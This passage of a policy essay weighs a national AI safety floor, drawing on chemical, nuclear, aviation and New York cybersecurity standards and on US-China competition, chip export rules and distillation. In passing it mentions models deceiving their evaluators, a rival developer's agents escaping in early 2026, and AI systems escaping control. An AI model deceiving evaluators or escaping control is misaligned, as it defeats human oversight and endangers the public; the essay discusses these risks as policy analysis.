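A developer's total safety budget would overstate the cost of a law, because the company would do much of that work anyway. Auditors could ask staff to record the hours they spend on tasks they would drop without the law, and the number of days a legal duty alone delayed a launch. Smaller competitors should keep the same records, and also track the sales they lose when a customer asks for documents that only larger rivals have.

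The value of predictability should show up in financial markets. If a national law makes a developer's future less risky, lenders should charge it less and the price of insuring against large swings in its shares should fall, even if the share price hardly moves. A developer that borrows $20 billion would save $50 million a year if its interest rate fell by a quarter of a percentage point, enough to cover the cost of the law in the Anthropic example. Researchers could test this by comparing how these costs change for frontier developers and for similar technology companies on days when Congress unexpectedly advances or blocks the FRONTIER Act.

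If borrowing costs and accident rates do not fall and customers do not spend more, the recorded hours and delays are a net loss to developers. The rule would fail the gain test if the leaders gained while challengers lost, even if the industry's total profit rose.

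## What shared safety standards did in other industries

Other industries have had shared safety standards for decades, so the results are easier to judge than those of an AI law that began this year. The four American cases below range from a trade association's code with no penalties to a federal agency that can keep a product off the market.

| Standard | Who wrote it | Who checked compliance | What violators faced |
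|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, chemical companies, since 1989 | The industry's trade association | Each company assessed itself; outside certifiers came later | Persuasion by other members; expulsion in theory |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since 1979 | The institute, which reactor operators fund | The institute's inspectors and engineers from other operators | Bad grades, dearer insurance, referral to the government regulator |
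| Aircraft certification | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA staff, and manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA | Fines, loss of delegated powers, grounding |
| New York's cybersecurity rules, financial companies, since 2017 | The state's financial regulator | Each company certifies itself yearly; state officials examine it | Fines and settlements |

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

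In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety standards that all its members had to adopt.

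The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year, and in the first decade the association expelled no members for failing to meet the codes. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". California's SB 53 has a similar design but adds a penalty.

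*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was. King and Lenox estimated the normal emissions for each plant given its size and products, then tracked whether each company's plants emitted more or less than that.

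Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left the programme. Their study is therefore better evidence that the programme did not reduce emissions than that it increased them. Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, which could have made Responsible Care look very successful to anyone who considered only that total.

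Companies that join such a programme may differ from those that don't, which makes comparing them unreliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join but would not reduce pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to a plant's size, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's average progress.

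The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership reduced them by about 69%. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI code might do more to stop agents from damaging a developer's own systems than to stop criminals from using a model against strangers.

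The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. Both pollution studies use earlier data, so they can't show whether certification fixed the problem.

The companies do seem to have gained from Responsible Care. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. Fewer accidents may partly explain the change. But on pollution, the programme helped the industry's reputation without helping the people who lived near its plants.

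### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals, with a regulator behind it

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the country and the industry. Utilities could make electricity in other ways, so one more accident might have led the government to close every reactor. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

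INPO's inspections are much more demanding than a signed self-assessment. Around 2010, its teams inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every 24 months, for five to six weeks at a time, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Engineers from other operators take part and bring good ideas back to their own companies. Chief executives hear the criticism in person, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture* in World Nuclear News. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates among the reasons the system works. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

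After a serious accident at one reactor, federal law can also require the owners of all the others to contribute to the damages. The limit on that contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor, but in 1979 it was only $5 million, so the fear of a general shutdown was probably the stronger motive then.

INPO could also call on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Joseph Rees, the political scientist who wrote the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

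American reactors became far more reliable, going from less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. At an electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour, that difference would be worth about $144 million a year to a 1,000-megawatt reactor, although price regulation passed some of the gain on to customers. The country has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979.

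It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and reactors had been operating for years before INPO existed. Competition helped too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that selling reactors to companies in competitive markets and merging their owners were associated with a 10% rise in output.

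INPO's inspections have also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time.

INPO keeps its grades confidential, as Google proposes to do with AI audits. The nuclear case suggests that secret grades can still improve safety if insurers and a strong regulator act on them.

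### Aircraft: delegated checks and the 737 MAX

Amodei modelled his proposal for testing AI on aircraft certification, in which a new design can't carry passengers until the FAA approves it. In the United States, passenger deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018. American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, with one passenger death in the whole period. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control explain some of this, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Certification has not stopped the industry from growing, and Americans boarded domestic flights 811 million times in 2019.

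The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and that Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the plane was approved. About 45 FAA employees oversaw 1,500 Boeing representatives. In an internal survey that November, 39% of the representatives surveyed said they had felt "undue pressure".

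While hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it did not tell pilots that the software existed. Federal guidelines assumed a pilot would react to such a fault within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing was not required to tell the FAA and did not do so. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA also raised concerns about faulty sensor data in 2016, but only inside the company. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

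The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA still misunderstood the software, partly because its guidance did not properly cover new technology in an existing model of aircraft. AI developers often release new versions of existing models, so an AI law with the same gap would miss much of the new technology.

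Fines had done little to prevent this. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of earlier safety cases, about 0.06% of its 2018 gross profit. After the crashes, governments around the world grounded the 737 MAX, which cost Boeing around $20 billion. The US grounding lasted 20 months. The power to stop sales is a much stronger threat than fines alone, but in this case regulators used it only after people had died. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who led the House investigation, complained that the FAA was reluctant even to consider civil penalties over the 737 MAX.

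The FAA also took away Boeing's power to certify that each finished 737 MAX was fit to fly, and later did the same for the 787. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing made the final checks in alternating weeks. Their findings were similar, so the FAA let Boeing resume the work in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This method is worth copying for AI, where officials could compare a developer's own tests with independent ones. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, though, and may have been more careful than usual. The power it regained also covers only finished planes, not the approval of new designs, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong.

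### New York's cybersecurity rules

Bores argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that New York has already shown that a safety floor works. Since 2017 the state has required banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to run a security programme, document it and report breaches. A 2019 law, the SHIELD Act, extended basic data security duties to any business that holds New Yorkers' private information. Bores points out that Wall Street did not leave and that New York is still the country's financial capital.

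He is right that finance stayed. According to the state comptroller, New York City had about 177,000 jobs in the securities industry in 2017 and about 200,000 in 2024. The city's share of the country's securities jobs has shrunk, but the decline began long before the rules.

This is weak evidence that the rules cost little, because moving to Delaware would not have helped. The 2017 rules apply to any company with a New York licence, and the SHIELD Act applies to anyone with New Yorkers' data, wherever the head office is. A company could escape only by giving up its New York customers. Many large Wall Street firms also answer mainly to federal regulators, so the 2017 rules never covered much of their business. A better test would be to count how many small insurers and lenders gave up their New York licences after 2017 and compare that with similar companies' exits from other states.

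Bores also says that New Yorkers' data are safer because the state enforces its minimum standards, and cites the attorney general's settlements and lawsuits. The financial regulator has also imposed penalties, including $1.5 million on a mortgage lender in 2021 and $2 million on PayPal in 2025. These cases show that officials enforce the rules, but not that hackers now steal less. To test that, researchers would have to compare data thefts at covered companies and similar exempt ones before and after 2017. Counting reported breaches would not be enough, because a duty to report raises the number even if security improves.

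Banks also had strong reasons to protect themselves without the rules. A hacked bank loses its own money and customers, and federal law already required banks to safeguard customers' data. Bores himself writes that the rules formalised what responsible companies were already doing. That would explain why few objected enough to leave, but legislators could not use it to predict how AI developers might respond to a rule that delayed their best models by two months.

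### When the standards worked

Bhopal and Three Mile Island each threatened a whole industry, but chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a code they could largely ignore, while nuclear operators let outsiders inspect them for weeks. One difference between the industries is the number of companies. Suppose a precaution costs one company $1 million and prevents $10 million in expected damage to the industry's reputation, with the benefit shared equally among all members. The study included about 160 Responsible Care members in 1996, so each would recover only $62,500. Each of 26 nuclear operators would recover about $385,000, which is still less than the precaution costs. Each of five frontier developers would recover $2 million, so it would take the precaution without a rule.

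Having few leading AI developers is therefore an advantage. But the calculation assumes that companies never take each other's customers, either after an accident or during a delay. This was closer to true for nuclear utilities, because most had their own territories and regulators set their prices. Taylor and Wolak argue that regulated revenue also limited what a utility could gain by taking risks. But competition does not always ruin safety. A historical study for the NRC found that airlines, railways and British nuclear power could keep reasonable safety records after deregulation, although it also found some harm to safety in all three.

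Someone outside the industry also has to be able to punish members, because competition law limits how far companies can penalise each other, and a trade association that expels a polluter loses that company's fees. INPO relied on insurers and the NRC for penalties it could not impose itself. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Boeing's oversight lacked such people, since the informed representatives worked for Boeing and the FAA officials did not fully understand the software.

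The oil industry tried to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and caused the worst offshore spill in American history. Claims Journal (2010) reported that a presidential commission was considering an industry safety body, which its co-chairman said would supplement strong federal regulation. The Oil & Gas Journal doubted that much of the model would transfer, because oil companies are more numerous and varied than nuclear operators, worry about trade secrets and face more antitrust risk when they cooperate. The commission wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

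The leading developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has few members, like INPO, but unlike INPO it has no government agency behind it, so it would depend on goodwill, like Responsible Care. It would be much closer to INPO if, after a bad assessment, a regulator could stop a model and insurers charged more.

### Where AI is harder

INPO can inspect a reactor every two years because the reactor changes slowly. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. An inspector who came every two years could miss a dozen models, which is a good argument for evaluators who work inside the company all year.

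AI inspectors also have fewer agreed tests. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing must bear and then bend one until it breaks. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model is deceiving the people who evaluate it. A binding standard could require every developer to run the best tests available, but passing them would be weaker evidence of safety than passing a load test is for a wing.

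King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's failings only because American law made chemical plants publish their emissions. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. An AI standard that covered only released models would miss incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, much as an emissions law that exempted everything inside the factory fence would miss leaks that started there.

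The most serious difference between AI and these industries is how much people can learn from experience. After 10 million flights without a fatal crash, a statistician can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3 in 10 million per flight. After 20 releases of frontier models without a catastrophe, the same method shows only that the risk is below about 14% per release. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. If the first AI catastrophe killed millions of people, changing the rules afterwards would be too late to save them.

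Developers and regulators would therefore have to learn mostly from near misses. Three Mile Island was one, and it changed the nuclear industry without killing anyone. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. California's first anonymised summary of AI incidents will not appear until 2027. By the time a developer learns from that summary how a rival's agents escaped in early 2026, it may have released several models with the same weakness.

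## Whether national rules hold when rivals are abroad

American nuclear operators could accept strict inspections without losing customers to foreign reactors, because their customers couldn't buy electricity from overseas. An AI model, however, can serve customers almost anywhere. Opponents of a national minimum safety standard therefore argue that it would bind only domestic developers and give foreign ones the market or a military advantage. In their view, domestic companies would lose sales, and the public would depend on foreign AI built to lower standards.

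The objection combines three claims: that rules slow developers noticeably, that foreign rivals are close enough to overtake them, and that a foreign lead would do harm. Nearly everyone has China in mind as the rival.

A government can avoid part of the problem by applying its minimum standards to every company that sells in the country. US airlines can't fly a new Airbus model until the FAA approves the design, and the EU AI Act covers American and Chinese developers that put models on the European market. Foreign developers would then have an advantage only in other countries, in military work and in research inside their own laboratories.

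### How much rules slow a developer

Nobody appears to have measured how much safety rules slow frontier developers. The American state laws require documents and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits, but none requires a delay. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and registration for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Chinese developers have kept improving quickly anyway, although these rules mainly restrict political content and may take less work to meet than tests for catastrophic risk.

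The effect of a law that did impose a delay would depend on its design. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of a Chinese rival, and a law makes it test each model for two more months before release. The lead of its public models would fall to five months and stay there, because the delays do not accumulate from one model to the next. If the law instead slowed the developer's progress by 25% while the rival continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by about a week every month and disappear after 28 months.

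While a model's release is delayed for testing, the developer's engineers can also use it internally, and rivals can't copy it because they can't query it. The delay could therefore reduce the developer's sales without erasing much of its research lead. But it would do little about accidents inside the laboratory, which is why Amodei wants a speed limit as well.

### How close China is

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder points out that it has stayed roughly constant in independent measurements. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*,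 puts the American lead at six to nine months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, said the performance gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. The two findings differ partly because they measure the gap in different units. If the best score rises by 0.4% a month, a rival that is 2.7% behind needs almost seven months to reach today's best. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's ranking, probably because the two used different tests.

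The gap may now be shorter than seven months. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But comparisons of public models leave out those that American developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so the actual gap may be larger. Zuckerberg warned that America could lose its lead through a month's delay, but the gap would have to be much smaller than most of these figures suggest for that to happen.

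China is much further behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much electricity its computers can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites that they examined seem likely to match it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 14 times as much capacity. A later update, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, raises the figure for the American site to the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, about 18 times Horinger's capacity.

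The gap is also unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and probably won't catch up by 2030.

A shortage of chips does not stop China from training a strong model. Epoch AI rates the Horinger site at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. If training ran at 15% of that speed, the site could complete 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about seven weeks. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. The shortage does more to limit how many experiments researchers can run before the final training and how many customers a company can serve afterwards.

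Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times China's computing power. As AI takes over more research, having more chips is like having more researchers. If American developers moved half of their chips to safety work, they would still have 4.5 times as many as China for everything else. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American developers had equal shares, each would have only 1.8 times the computing power of a single Chinese programme, and a national speed limit would be riskier than the totals suggest.

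### Chip controls and copied answers

Washington also tries to preserve its lead by holding China back. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to prevent this.

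The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

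If the controls work, they give American lawmakers more room to set minimum safety standards. Their main weakness is distillation, because a Chinese developer can pay for an American model's answer once and train on it repeatedly. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

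American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

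This dispute matters for the safety floor because a developer that depends on answers from American models will slow down when American progress does. In the earlier example, a law slowed American progress by a quarter, and the seven-month lead lasted 28 months. If the law also slowed the Chinese rival by a tenth, the lead would last about 47 months. Politicians who think China mostly copies therefore have less reason to fear that it would pull ahead during an American slowdown. If Chinese developers rely more on their own ideas, that fear is better founded, and blocking distillation would help less.

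### What harm a Chinese lead would do

American developers would lose sales to a better Chinese model, but American users might gain from it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers already build products on Chinese open models. A business that pays less for an equally good model is better off, whichever country the model comes from.

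Military power is a more serious concern. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A country with much better hacking tools could find flaws in its opponent's systems faster than the opponent could repair them.

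A Chinese lead could also increase the risk of accidents. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all scored far below the three leading American developers in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, although xAI, which is also American, scored below two of the Chinese companies. But an AI system that escapes control could harm Americans wherever its developer is, so winning the race with an unsafe model would not protect them.

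An invented example shows how these dangers trade off. Suppose an American developer that builds the most powerful AI first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without a safety floor and 5% with one, while a Chinese developer would have a 15% chance either way. If China has a 10% chance of being first without the floor, the total risk is 10.5%. Adding the floor lowers that risk as long as China's chance of being first stays below 55%. Suppose Americans also consider the military consequences of a Chinese lead as bad as another 20 percentage points of catastrophic risk. The floor is then worthwhile only if China's chance stays below 25%. Two people could agree on every fact about chips and models and still disagree about the floor because they assess that military harm differently.

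### Which way rules spread

In the Delaware effect, governments loosen rules to attract companies. The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and it was too large a market for carmakers to abandon. Once they were making cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. Other states and Congress later moved towards California's standards.

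The Delaware effect depends on companies being able to escape a law by moving. A developer cannot escape the European rules by moving its headquarters, because those rules apply to sales in Europe. It can move its training more easily, and governments compete hard for data centres. Rules on dangerous research inside a laboratory are therefore easier to undercut than rules on products. Governments have also loosened AI laws recently, including Colorado's AI Act and the EU's deadline for high-risk systems, though a lawsuit and missing technical standards were part of the reason.

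Developers have sometimes extended European requirements to the rest of the world and sometimes kept them in Europe.

| European law or order | What the company did |
|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | Microsoft offered the main new privacy rights to customers worldwide |
| GDPR, 2018 | Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms to its American ones |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI let users everywhere keep their chats out of training, but gave Europeans a special form for objecting to the use of their data |
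| GDPR and training data, 2024 | Meta withheld a model from the EU and released it elsewhere |
| AI Act, 2026 | OpenAI wrote one safety framework to meet both European and Californian law |

Cost explains much of this pattern. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a $20 million safety evaluation costs the same whether the developer releases the model only in Europe or everywhere. Monitoring adds to the cost of every request, so a developer can save money by switching it off outside Europe. The California effect is therefore likely for tests before release and protection against theft, and much less likely for monitoring, refusals and launch dates.

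The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", disputes the idea that strict rules explain why Europe has so few technology giants. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that American companies do not owe their success to their government's choice not to regulate them. She points instead to Europe's fragmented market, smaller supply of venture capital, harsher bankruptcy laws and weaker appeal to skilled immigrants. Her argument gives good reason to doubt that a modest safety law would end America's lead. Rules can still do harm, though, and the studies of the GDPR found real losses among small companies.

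### Models that cross borders

National minimum standards are hardest to enforce on open-weight models. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the R1 model and run it without DeepSeek's help.

If open-weight models stay about four months behind, a law that keeps a dangerous ability out of American products may delay an attacker by only about that long. That time is still useful, because a floor could require developers who discover a dangerous new hacking skill to give hospitals and power companies a head start on updating their software, like the one Anthropic gave selected organisations with Mythos Preview. But software updates can't protect people against a new pathogen, so a few months' delay is worth less against biological attacks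 unless governments use it to prepare vaccines or control laboratory supplies.

Lawmakers could also require cloud companies to check the open-weight models they host. This would cover most businesses but not a criminal with private hardware. Openness has an advantage too, because in Gan's model full publication removes the contest that drives developers to race. However, that model leaves out attackers.

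### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on narrower problems. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent said the dialogue should also let each side share its methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

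At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, AsiaOne reports. Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither the agreement nor Xi's call for coordination limits what either country may train or release.

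Even the incident channel is vague. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on a government being willing to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Australia, a close American ally, heard about the Medicare break-in months late.

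### Checking that a rival complies

A country can break a treaty undetected if the treaty doesn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. The violation endangered the Soviet public as well as other countries, which had little way of discovering it.

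Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories. Satellites can locate a site like Horinger, but estimates of its capacity could be wrong by a factor of two, and photographs can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Developers would declare their large training runs, and inspectors would collect records from randomly chosen chips and check that they matched. Suppose a country secretly uses 10,000 of its million chips, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 random chips, the chance that none of them was used for that run is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

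The calculation holds only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. They could not inspect chips that a government had smuggled or built in secret, so they would also have to track production and sales. The job gets harder every year because better algorithms let developers train equally dangerous models with fewer chips. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

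### Restraint and race talk

Some people conclude that restraint without China would be reckless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research, after which a lead of a few months could become decisive. A country well ahead could give up some of its lead to work on safety, but a country with a rival just behind it could not. On this view, America should protect its lead first so that it can slow down at the critical moment. The danger is that nobody will recognise that moment, or that the lead will always seem too small to allow slowing down.

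Others think that companies use talk of a race with foreign rivals to block every rule. Mark Zuckerberg came to a 2018 Senate hearing with notes for arguing that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang opposed new AI rules at home but lobbied to sell chips to China. Nvidia replies that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Politicians can also sincerely overestimate a rival. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead.

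An argument can be both self-serving and correct, so lawmakers should ask how much each proposed rule would reduce the American lead over China. Requiring incident reports or audits would hardly affect it. Limiting the pace of American AI development for a year might eliminate most or all of it. Such a limit would be much easier to defend if China accepted a similar one that inspectors could verify.

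### How to tell whether a floor is sustainable

Researchers could measure the American lead over China by running the same secret tests on both countries' best models every few months, before and after a law setting minimum standards takes effect. The tests should cover unreleased American models, which evaluators inside the companies could run. If the lead shrank after the law took effect, that would suggest, but not prove, that the law was responsible, because new Chinese chips or algorithms could have the same effect. Developers' records of which experiments and launches the law had delayed would help separate these causes.

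Sales in countries without such rules would show whether the floor leads customers to choose foreign rivals. Researchers could compare what Brazilian or Indonesian companies spend on American and Chinese models for tasks the rules affect, such as biology and cybersecurity, and for tasks they barely affect, such as translation. If the American share of spending fell by ten percentage points for biology and cybersecurity but only two for translation, the floor would be a likely cause. If it fell equally for both kinds of task, price or quality would be a better explanation.

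Congress could also decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, it could require two extra months of testing but suspend this duty if American developers' lead fell below three months in two consecutive measurements. Audits and incident reports would continue, since they cause almost no delay. An independent body would have to measure the lead, because a developer that wanted to launch early would have an incentive to say that China was catching up.
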